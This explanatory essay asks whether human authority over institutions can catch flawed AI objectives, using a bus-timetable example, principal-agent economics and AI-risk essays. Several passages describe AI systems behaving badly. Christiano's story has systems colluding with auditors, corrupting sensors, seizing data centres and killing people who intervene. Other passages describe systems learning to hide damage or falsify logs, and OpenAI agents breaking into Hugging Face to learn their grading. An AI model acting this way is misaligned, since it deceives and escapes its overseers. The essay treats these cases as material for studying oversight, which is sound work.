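# Can human authority over institutions correct flawed objectives built in by AI?

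## Formal authority, real authority and the steps of correction

Human authority over an institution is the recognised right of certain people to decide what it does and to overrule those who act for it. City councils, ministers and company boards hold this right. AI systems now do a growing share of the work under them, from drafting plans to scoring applications, but the people at the top can still refuse a proposal or switch a system off. They can use that power to remove a wrong objective from a system only if somebody finds the objective first, and a person with the right to reject a plan may be unable to tell that it should be rejected.

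In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over how much of this authority people should keep. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than people, and believe that in many cases it should. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over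 the future".

Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that he argued AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished governing society, which he does not want AI to do, from completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he sees much to gain. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes his complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without "taking seriously the difficult questions that lie behind these slogans".

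Wang, Altman and Amodei all spoke in favour of human control or democratic oversight. Their dispute does not settle how much such control can achieve when the people exercising it cannot judge what they approve. Altman had raised that problem a year earlier. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him on AI systems so embedded in society that people "can't really understand what they're doing" but have to rely on them anyway, including a US president who "cannot do better". The president in that scenario still holds the legal powers of the office. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose remarks Castro presented alongside the dispute, has a similar fear that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, in a world that otherwise looks much the same.

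### A bus timetable without the slow stops

Suppose a city council wants residents to get where they need to go, including the old and the ill. It buys an AI system to design the bus timetable and judges the result by punctuality, the share of buses that reach their stops on time. Some stops are slow. Outside the hospital, passengers with wheelchairs and walking frames need a minute or two to board, and a bus delayed there stays late for the rest of its route. Timetables without such stops score better, so the system chooses one of those. Punctuality rises, and the council approves the timetable, then approves another the next year.

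The council has all the *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, overrule or shut down. *Real authority* is effective control over what is decided, and whoever has the information holds it. In this city the system has most of it, since no councillor knows why the system includes or leaves out a given stop. Punctuality is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. The system has a *flawed objective*, a built-in goal that differs from what its owners or the public want.

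Some of the timetable's faults will come to light anyway. If it sends two long buses down the same narrow street every morning, they will block each other and run late, and the delays will appear in the monthly punctuality report. This is *visible harm*, which shows up in evidence the people in charge already look at. The missing hospital stop is a *metric-invisible flaw*, one that leaves every measure they use looking normal or good. Patients who have given up on the bus don't affect its punctuality figures. If the council clears up the traffic jams each year while the list of dropped stops grows, the result is *silent accumulation*, the build-up of metric-invisible flaws alongside the repair of visible ones.

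To find the patient, the council needs *independent measurement*, which is evidence from a source that nobody built, trained or selected the system to satisfy. A household travel survey or the hospital's own count of missed appointments would do. Without such evidence, the council's yearly vote is *rubber-stamping*, which is approval without the knowledge, time or evidence needed to refuse for good reason. *Correctability* is the practical ability to notice a flaw, trace it to its cause, decide to change it and carry the change out.

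Designing a timetable is a task in Amodei's sense. Few people would call it handing over government, even though it determines who in the city can reach a doctor.

### Why a sensible principal approves what she has not checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the standard economic treatment of the distinction between formal and real authority. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Aghion and Tirole argue that shareholders and presidents control so little of what they have the right to control because their subordinates know more.

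In their model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent works for her. They face several possible projects that look alike at the start, and at most one can go ahead. The principal's favourite is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth b to him, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. At least one project is bad enough that choosing at random is worse on average than doing nothing. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns everything with probability E and nothing otherwise, and the agent does the same with probability e. The disutility of this effort, g_P(E) for the principal and g_A(e) for the agent, rises more and more steeply as the probability approaches one.

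If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite option, whatever the agent has proposed. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. The agent's proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, and this is his real authority. Suppose the council knows the payoffs with probability E = 0.1 and the timetable system with probability e = 0.9. Although the council can legally overrule the system in every case, the system's proposal decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, the council's own judgement decides 10%, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act.

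Her approval makes sense because of a number α, which Aghion and Tirole call the congruence parameter. The agent's favourite project is worth αB to the principal on average, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. A second parameter, β, does the same job for the agent: when she gets her favourite, he can expect βb. The expected payoffs are

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

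An uninformed principal can approve the proposal, which brings her αB on average, refuse it, which brings her zero, or choose a project herself, which loses on average. Approval is her best choice whenever α is positive. With α = 0.8, the council in the example expects 0.1B + 0.81 × 0.8B, or 0.748B, before subtracting the effort it spends on checking. A council that refused everything it did not understand would get 0.1B. Even at α = 0.2, where interests mostly diverge, approving proposals it does not understand would bring the council 0.262B, still more than refusing them.

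How hard the principal looks follows from the same payoff. She keeps checking until a little more chance of being informed costs as much as it gains her:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

The left side is the gain from checking. At α = 0.8, it is 0.6B if the agent is informed half the time and 0.28B if the agent is informed nine times in ten. Making the timetable system this much more capable therefore cuts the reward for checking it by more than half. A council that responds sensibly will check less, and so can lose control without anyone being lazy or negligent.

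Aghion and Tirole describe several circumstances that push real authority further down the hierarchy. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. She checks an urgent decision only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the agent enough. Better performance measurement has the same effect, because an agent rewarded for measured results more often has something worth proposing, which gives her less reason to check. In the model that trust is well placed because the measured result is the principal's own profit, but the council measures punctuality, so its trust may be misplaced.

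### Where the model may not fit

The agent in the model pursues private benefits such as an easier job or a better career. The algebra doesn't require an agent with desires, so b can also stand for the score that a system's design rewards. Aghion and Tirole's agent puts in less effort when he expects his superior to overrule him, which gives her a reason to check less. A timetable program doesn't put in less effort when it is overruled more often, so the council could check more often without that loss.

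The most important assumption is that the principal knows α. Aghion and Tirole take this as given, and it may be close to true for a chief executive who has known a division manager for years. A council with a new AI system has to guess. Suppose it believes α is 0.8 when the true value is 0.2. It will check as though the gain from checking were 0.28B, when the real gain is 0.82B. The council cannot correct this mistake from its own approval record, because the share of cases decided by the system's proposal, (1 − E)e, does not contain α. That share is 81% whether or not the system serves the city's passengers well.

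α can also be negative. Suppose the system's favourite timetable does, on average, damage worth half of B, so that α = −0.5. The council's expected payoff is then 0.1B − 0.405B, a loss, and it would do better to refuse whatever it does not understand. Aghion and Tirole exclude this case by assuming that the principal likes the agent's project, even one that does not suit her, at least as well as no project. They say in a footnote that their result depends on this assumption. Where some projects do harm, they suggest that the principal can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules the harmful ones out, as long as she can verify it. Formal authority has real value in such cases. The council could insist on a list of every dropped stop and the people who used it, but it would first have to suspect that it should ask about stops.

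More hopefully, the model also implies that an informed principal can estimate α by counting disagreements, since in the simplest version α is the chance that both parties favour the same project. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, both sides are informed in about nine decisions out of a hundred. At α = 0.8 the council should disagree with the system in about two of those nine, and at α = 0.2 in about seven. A few hundred decisions would be enough to tell a trustworthy system from a bad one, even for a council that seriously examines only one in ten. But this works only if the council is informed in Aghion and Tirole's sense, which means knowing what each project is really worth to the principal. If the council only reads the punctuality figures more carefully, it will agree with the system all nine times.

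### Notice, trace, decide, carry out

To correct a flawed objective, people must notice that something is wrong, trace it to the objective, decide on a change and carry it out. Formal authority guarantees only the third of these steps, the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence for dangerous AI systems: detect, understand, decide, intervene. It adds that the steps can overlap, and that an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. A metric-invisible flaw gives no such sign on the instruments people are watching.

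Noticing a flaw takes evidence. The council has the authority to order a travel survey, but surveys cost money, and nobody has a reason to ask for one while the punctuality chart climbs every quarter. OpenAI has recently emphasized this step. In its statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say who would check that laboratories keep to the rules.

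Tracing is hard because the same symptom can have many causes. Fewer patients might be taking the bus because fares rose or because the hospital opened a new car park. Even if the council finds the missing stop, it may treat it as a one-off mistake and restore the stop without changing the punctuality target. Next year's timetable may then drop the stop outside the day centre for the elderly instead. Whether a repair corrects the objective or only one of its effects depends almost entirely on tracing.

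The next step is the vote. The council's right here is beyond dispute, but having the right does not give it grounds for using it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in place but cannot exercise independent judgement in practice. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence or the authority to refuse. They warn that a high rate of unchanged approvals can mean either that the system is good or that the review is a formality. The missing α in (1 − E)e implies the same. They suggest, among other measures, planting known errors in the material and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would be a real test for the council, provided that some of the planted errors were wrongly omitted stops and not just buses that would run late.

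Carrying out the change requires a working alternative. By the time the council votes to restore the slow stops, it may have let its human schedulers go, and the drivers' rosters and school start times may depend on what the system produces every spring. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep both legal authority and physical access to a system and still find intervention increasingly difficult because it has nothing to replace the system with. They do not regard this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over make interruption easier. A city that kept two schedulers and had them plan a few routes by hand each year would pay their salaries every year, probably without any gain in punctuality.

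## Christiano's story: a society that sees only good reports

The city council could at least order a travel survey from people who have nothing to do with the timetable. In April 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), posted a short story about a society that gradually loses this option. Nearly every institution in it ends up in the council's position, and machines eventually build and run the instruments that people would use to check on other machines.

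EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes two views of such futures. Some people think society will see and fix problems as they arise, while others think the important ones will stay hidden until people lose control. In his story, Christiano tries to explain how problems could stay hidden even from people who look hard for them.

### From judging designs to judging results

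The story opens with an economic boom. Machine-learning systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, invest money based on forecasts and audits from other such systems, and help the US military choose its weapons. At first people can follow what is going on, but eventually engineers can't say why one robot is better than another, or how much less robust a factory plan is because it saves money. Arguments about investments come to depend on predictions that even investors find alien.

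People therefore stop judging designs and judge results. Companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, savings grow, and the cities survive in war games. Christiano argues in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the less people understand about a domain, the more sense it makes to do what the system proposes, see what happens and train the system on the outcome. Similarly, someone who breeds an organism for fitness looks at how well it does and ignores how it makes its decisions.

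The change limits what people can object to. An engineer who understands the plans for a bridge can reject them before anyone builds it, but someone who judges by results has to wait for the bridge to crack, and will miss the crack unless they are looking at the right part.

### Fraud, penalties and more sensors

Some of the early results are fake. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and by the time regulators close the fund, people have lost a lot of money. A factory's management system colludes with the auditors who value its output to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it, so that headquarters hears all is well.

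People fix these harms without much trouble because they are visible, even if they take months to appear. They penalise the adviser heavily whenever a fraud later comes to light. They replace inflated audits with corrected figures and penalise the factory's system. They observe the city by satellite instead of relying on messages from it. Systems trained this way learn to treat the current report as only a clue to what will eventually count, including whether anything looks suspicious next year.

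This prevents most of the crude ways to cheat. But people are still rewarding the factory's system for a report that looks good, even though the report must now look good a year later as well as in December. That is closer to rewarding it for running an honest factory, but it still isn't the same thing.

People then audit the auditors. They put cameras in the auditors' offices and record their email so that a threat against one of them would leave a trace, and if somebody tampers with one camera, a hundred others can record it. This approach also works against serious dangers. When small drones become able to rob and kidnap without anyone knowing who sent them, governments respond with surveillance and record-keeping that make somebody answerable for every attack. Hardly anyone understands how these measures work. People judge them by their results too, and the cities are safe.

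### Warnings that nobody can assess

By this time factories mostly make parts for other factories, and chief executives decide little except how to delegate. They can talk about their companies because AI assistants supply the talking points. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the executives have all the formal authority but very little real authority. People could still shut everything down and leave the new factories idle while experts worked out what they do. But no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and the forecasts that show this also come from AI systems. Life is also good, with beautiful new homes and better products, and nobody can easily say what the harm is.

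For a time, watchdog systems can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on what they learn. But a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and as the explanations get harder to follow, people lose the ability to tell real warnings from bogus ones. They can consult an AI auditor that reports no problem, or a more sceptical one that always reports a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. If they take a factory apart, they find masses of machinery whose purpose they can't work out, and they have to ask another AI system whether the factory makes consumer goods or weapons.

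In the end the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report shows it. AI systems put security holes into the sensors, destroy some of them, seize the data centres and fill the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Every measure on which people had trained the AI systems is now at its best possible value. Experts in the story are not especially surprised. They could improve the sensors only by imagining a new kind of trouble and how it might show up, and they did this at human speed while the automated world accelerated.

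The story's ending needs stronger assumptions than its middle. In the middle, warnings lose their meaning as soon as the systems grow complicated faster than people's understanding of them. The sensors fail at the end only if many systems attack them at around the same time and no earlier, clumsier attempt has exposed those systems. A reader can doubt that attack and still accept that people had long since lost the means of knowing whether their institutions served them.

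### The essay behind the story

Most of this mechanism appeared two years earlier in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, because each attempt produces a quick result, but Bob cannot learn this way whether Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well institutions can achieve measurable goals and how well they can achieve goals that are hard to measure.

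He expects the proxies to stop tracking the things they stand for. Police forces that try to reduce complaints end up suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have done so. For a while, people can keep up by noticing such problems, improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions. Eventually this repair work becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people leave it to trial and error as well, which again optimizes for something easy to measure.

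The 2021 story largely expands on that "for a while". In it, society makes a series of sensible repairs, each of which works. Christiano makes this society unusually competent so that nobody can blame the outcome on carelessness.

In the other half of *What failure looks like*, which is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, Christiano writes that leaders may one day find that "despite their nominal authority" they do not control what their institutions do. Military commanders might issue an order and see it ignored, which would at least show them that they had lost control. For most of the 2021 story, though, nobody disobeys anyone, because the reports never give a leader reason to issue the order that would expose the loss. Christiano also warns in *What failure looks like* that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one that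 would alarm them.

### The selection argument in numbers

Both texts rely on an argument about selection. New systems keep introducing flaws, some that metrics show and some that they miss. People repair what they notice, so they remove the visible flaws faster. The remaining flaws are therefore increasingly ones that metrics miss, even if no system hides anything.

Invented numbers make it easier to see how strong the effect is. Suppose that each year brings 60 visible flaws and 40 metric-invisible ones, and that the year's repairs then remove 80% of all the visible flaws present and 5% of the invisible ones, which people find by luck. If n is the number of new flaws of one kind per year and r is the share that repairs remove, the stock left at the end of year t is

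S_t = (1 − r)(S_{t−1} + n)

The stock stops growing when a year's repairs remove exactly as many flaws as the year brings in. Setting S_t equal to S_{t−1} gives the long-run level:

S = (1 − r)n / r

This is 0.2 × 60 / 0.8 = 15 for visible flaws and 0.95 × 40 / 0.05 = 760 for invisible ones. Visible flaws are only about 2% of what remains, although they made up most of what came in.

The two stocks also change at very different speeds. The visible one reaches 12 after the first year and is nearly level by the third. The invisible one is 38 after one year, 305 after ten and 488 after twenty. A manager who counts known faults would see 75 every year, watch her staff repair 60 of them, and have no sign that anything was getting worse.

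Removing more of the visible flaws would barely reduce the total. If the staff removed 95% of them, the number of visible flaws would fall from 15 to about 3, and the total from 775 to 763. Raising the removal rate for invisible flaws from 5% to 30% would cut their number from 760 to about 93. An organisation with these numbers should spend any extra money on independent measurement, even if it misses most of the invisible flaws.

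Training can make things worse than this. In his talk, Christiano imagines an AI system that wrecks a server and gets a low score from a person. The system may learn to leave servers alone, or it may learn to make sure that nobody ever finds out. Both lessons avoid the penalty, and he does not know which one training would produce. He calls the danger "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct". If the system learns to hide the damage, the repair has turned a visible flaw into an invisible one. If only one in ten repaired flaws came back the next year in hidden form, there would be 46 new invisible flaws a year, and the total number of invisible flaws would eventually level off at 874.

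Christiano also does not expect a steady series of worsening incidents to reveal the problem. A system might begin by flattering the person who scores it, then write code that defeats simple tests, then falsify the logs. But once it can predict that people will respond to each trick with closer checks, small tricks work against its own aims. Visible misbehaviour would then stop whether the system had become honest or merely careful, so people could not tell which had happened from a clean record. Experiments might distinguish the two, and he expects them to give clear evidence in advance if the danger is real.

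| Assumption changed | Visible flaws left in the long run | Invisible flaws left in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 760 |
| Repairs remove 95% of visible flaws | 3 | 760 |
| Repairs remove 30% of invisible flaws | 15 | 93 |
| One in ten repaired visible flaws returns in hidden form | 15 | 874 |
| One in ten leftover invisible flaws becomes visible each year | 22 | 262 |

The arithmetic gives the number of flaws, not their severity. Most of the 760 could be trivial, like the removal of a bus stop that nobody used. There is some reason to expect this, since people have more ways of noticing a flaw that does great damage. But a single serious flaw among them could still do more harm than all the rest combined.

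It also assumes that a hidden flaw stays hidden until someone happens to find it. Many flaws surface in other ways, as when patients who can't reach the hospital complain or a local newspaper hears about them. In the last row of the table, a tenth of the leftover hidden flaws become visible each year, and people then repair them as they repair other visible flaws. This cuts the stock of hidden flaws by about two thirds, to 262. If half became visible each year, the stock would be 72. The accumulation of hidden flaws therefore depends heavily on how quickly the flaws that the metrics miss come to light.

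Christiano's story is pessimistic about whether time will help people find and correct flaws. His society penalises any flaw that comes to light, even years later, so the systems learn to avoid flaws that people would eventually discover. Waiting then doesn't help, because the only flaws left are those that would stay hidden. This is plausible for systems that can predict what people will discover, but much less plausible for a timetable program, which cannot foresee a newspaper story.

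### How likely Christiano thinks this is

In Christiano's story, which he does not offer as a forecast, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story falls around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales. He expects people to have more time to work on the problem than they do in the story, which also leaves out the large amount of alignment research that people would be doing with AI's help. But he also suspects that a real society would be less united and less capable than the fictional one, and that things might turn into an obvious mess much earlier.

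Christiano's median outcome is that people get AI systems to try to do what their operators want, well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the talk, he puts the chance of the failures he describes at "tens of percent" rather than "very likely". He knew of no solution that seemed really good to him, but he knew of many approaches that might work. Optimists start from much the same uncertainty and think that ordinary oversight, competing systems and honest AI advisers will contribute most to preventing these failures.

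### Companies that their boards cannot judge

Every machine in Christiano's story has the wrong aim, and he thinks giving each the right one would prevent the disaster. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), posted shortly before Christiano's story, describes a similar one in which repairing individual systems or companies is not enough.

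The story begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers and soon makes the decisions itself. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than anyone else, and they grow into a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Loosely speaking, each company tries to maximise production in its industry, but its systems' actual objectives are encoded in large networks of parameters that nobody can interpret.

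Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies still have human boards, whose members are worried but can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts don't help, because competition law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing so well that nobody can prove harm. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, the drinking water and the oxygen.

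Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. To show that his story has the same property, he retells it with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, governments notice and demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how that spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Shutting down the web of companies would mean civil war against them and everyone who relies on them.

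Christiano's society fails because it can't notice the flaw, whereas Critch's governments notice it but can't carry out a lasting correction. If one board found the flawed objective in its own company and replaced it, the company would produce less, lose business to its rivals and shrink, while the rest of the web carried on. Critch therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure and change the rules under which companies deal with each other, as well as improve individual systems. He doesn't treat the bad outcome as inevitable, and points out that some industries have competed to raise safety standards. His story is weakest where it assumes that no such competition begins. Customers might pay for extra safety if they could recognise which companies were safer, so much depends on whether anyone can measure the difference in safety.

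### Institutions that stop needing people

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) works even if no sensors are corrupted and no single machine has a wrong aim. The paper gives two reasons why economies and states serve people. The first is that people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so a company that wants to grow has to deal with human workers and customers. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate.

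The authors think this dependence does more than voting to keep states responsive to citizens, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent. Their closest example of its absence is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and tends to listen less to citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. If AI systems do most of the work and bring in most of the revenue, every state could become like this. Each system might do its own task exactly as specified while the institution as a whole drifted away from what people want.

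A driverless bus service shows the difference from Christiano's argument. Drivers and fare-paying passengers have some power over an ordinary bus company because it can't run without them. If the service needed no drivers and got its money from a tax on data centres, it would lose almost nothing when patients stopped riding. The council might have a perfect travel survey and know about every missing stop, but the pressure that used to make someone act on that knowledge would be gone.

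People keep formal authority for a long time in this account. Politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People would "nominally maintain sovereignty", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Oversight boards might also remain, relying on other AI systems to report what the first ones had done.

Some repairs would make matters worse. When people lose their jobs to AI, the harm is visible, and the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI profits and share them out. This would replace lost income but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. A government that judged the policy by household income would consider it a success. To detect such changes, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking influence separately from welfare: the share of the economy that goes to AI, the fraction of major company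 decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They admit that many of the systems they want to measure have no external standard for how well they serve people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out conflict. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and he expects this to divert or even reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they mostly expect it to fail, because companies use their wealth to shape politics and opinion, and automated police can stop a protest before it grows. Neither side offers a way to estimate how strong the resistance would be.

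Public anger, however, needs no metric, a point the selection argument leaves out. Jedlička recalls the old example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank is failing can bring it down even if its accounts are sound. Voters might likewise turn against a system whose indicators all look good. But their anger would not show where the flaw is. *What failure looks like* allows for popular movements for reform but predicts that they will be poorly aimed. Residents who distrust AI could vote the timetable system out of their city, but the hospital would get its stop back only if whoever drew up the next timetable knew the stop had been removed.

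## The case that oversight, competition and AI advice will catch errors

An injured patient's lawyer, a rival software firm or a councillor with a good AI assistant might find the missing hospital stop without the punctuality chart. Optimists about correction think that many people have a reason to look for such errors, and that AI will spread slowly enough for them to do so.

### Institutions that slow AI down

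The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

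The argument rests on the many steps between a new capability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and buyers adopt them and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives companies, professions and governments many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power, such as malpractice law, also lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

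Narayanan and Kapoor's guide uses medicine as an example. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who simply handed decisions to a chatbot would face malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that even unreliable AI is very helpful for finding errors.

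As AI takes over more tasks, they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. According to a summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, this means specifying tasks, monitoring, auditing and intervening when necessary, with familiar safeguards such as circuit breakers, which stop a process automatically. People don't have to approve every action for this to work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that limits on what a system may do can reduce the burden on its supervisors. If the council forbade its timetable system to remove any stop within 300 metres of a hospital, it would not have to check every timetable for that mistake.

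Courts can make suppliers share the work of checking. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. A supplier of timetable software that couldn't avoid liability by citing the council's right to check would have a strong reason to check first.

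Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest above all in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they recall the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and fifteen-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites. Companies defended themselves successfully by paying outsiders to report security holes, testing their software automatically and getting better at issuing patches, rather than by restricting access to computers. Tools that found holes on a scale no person could match were free to download, and defenders had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems.

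A council could copy this by paying residents for each report of a journey that the new timetable has made impossible. Residents might report the problem with the hospital stop within weeks.

### Time without evidence

The bounty works in computer security partly because the finder can prove the fault by breaking in. A resident who reports the missing stop can prove only that it is missing, and the council still has to decide whether that is a fault. If the council judges the system by punctuality, it will conclude that the system is working well.

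Lawsuits have a similar weakness because they depend on a victim knowing what caused the harm. A patient who misses an appointment may blame the traffic or herself. An article in Lawfare argues that liability should have an important but subsidiary role in governing advanced AI, and that administrative regulation would probably be preferable if only one were possible. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that looks for hidden flaws may create evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure that developers investigate.

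Slow adoption helps less than it first appears to, because it reduces the number of flaws but not the proportion that are invisible. If AI spread half as fast in the earlier invented example and brought in half as many flaws each year, the long-run number of visible flaws would fall from 15 to 7.5 and the number of invisible ones from 760 to 380. The benefit of slow adoption therefore depends heavily on whether people use the extra time to build independent measurement.

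The institutions that slow AI down can also slow repairs, even when everybody involved can see the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the enormous costs of not modernising it have become apparent.

They also concede in their guide that the rise of AI companions, and some of the harm done by flattering chatbots, took most observers by surprise. They argue that unpredictable effects make resilience more valuable, because institutions will have to react to harms they didn't foresee. But in 2026 they called governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many local bodies to work together, which the US federal government isn't good at.

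The guide also said that controlling AI without first aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think known control methods would have prevented the break-in. They concede that controlling increasingly capable agents will need serious investment, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they maintain that the break-in supports their view that danger grows gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

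The episode is good evidence about visible harm. The victim of a break-in wants to know what happened and has machines that hold traces of it. A timetable that has quietly become worse for the sick has no victim trying to find out what happened, so the episode gives little reason to expect anyone to notice the problem early.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most relevant concession, about open-ended work, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces STABL, a research organisation that will study how AI affects society and what slows those effects. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

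Kapoor and colleagues see the chasm between easily checked tasks and open-ended work as one reason to doubt forecasts that extrapolate from the easily checked tasks. The chasm might also keep people in charge of open-ended work for longer. But it closely resembles Christiano's gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. If AI is much better at raising punctuality than at judging whether a bus network serves its city, institutions will improve rapidly on their proxies but get comparatively poor help in questioning them. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions need serious reform for related reasons, and they plan to measure specific benefits and harms of AI after its adoption, which would supply some of the evidence the rest of their argument needs.

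### Rivals, insurers and short sellers

Markets reward people for finding other people's mistakes, and those people don't need the council's permission to look. A rival software firm could analyse the council's passenger data, show that the timetable no longer serves the hospital and offer a better one. An insurer that covers fifty cities against lawsuits could notice, without understanding the software, that cities using one product pay out more, then raise their premiums or demand an audit. Someone who suspects that a software firm is less successful than it appears could borrow its shares and sell them, publish proof, and make a profit if the price falls before they buy the shares back.

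Customers also put pressure on AI operators. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI notes that people harmed by an AI system they use can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using it, which gives the operator a reason to invest in safety. This pressure weakens when the harm is hard to detect or switching is difficult, and people who were never customers can't apply it at all. A patient at the hospital, for example, has no contract with the software firm to cancel, because the firm's customer is the council.

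Markets punish some algorithmic errors quickly, particularly where the company that makes the error also pays for it, as when a company overpays for houses because its own software set the prices too high. But competition won't restore the hospital stop to the bus timetable if the council awards its contract for punctuality, because a rival that includes the stop will lose to one that leaves it out. The insurer sees only claims, and patients who don't know what caused their trouble don't file any. The short seller needs a flaw that will cost the firm money once it becomes public, but dropping slow stops may have won the firm more contracts. In that case, more competitors would mean more firms trying to drop slow stops.

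In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni described markets in which buyers can't judge what they have bought. A buyer can judge the colour of a coat before paying for it and the taste of a meal by eating it. But a patient whose surgeon removes his appendix may feel the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. Darby and Karni called the need for the operation a credence quality, because the patient has to take it on trust. Competition alone doesn't remove the surgeon's temptation to operate unnecessarily, because patients can't tell which surgeons are honest and so can't reward them.

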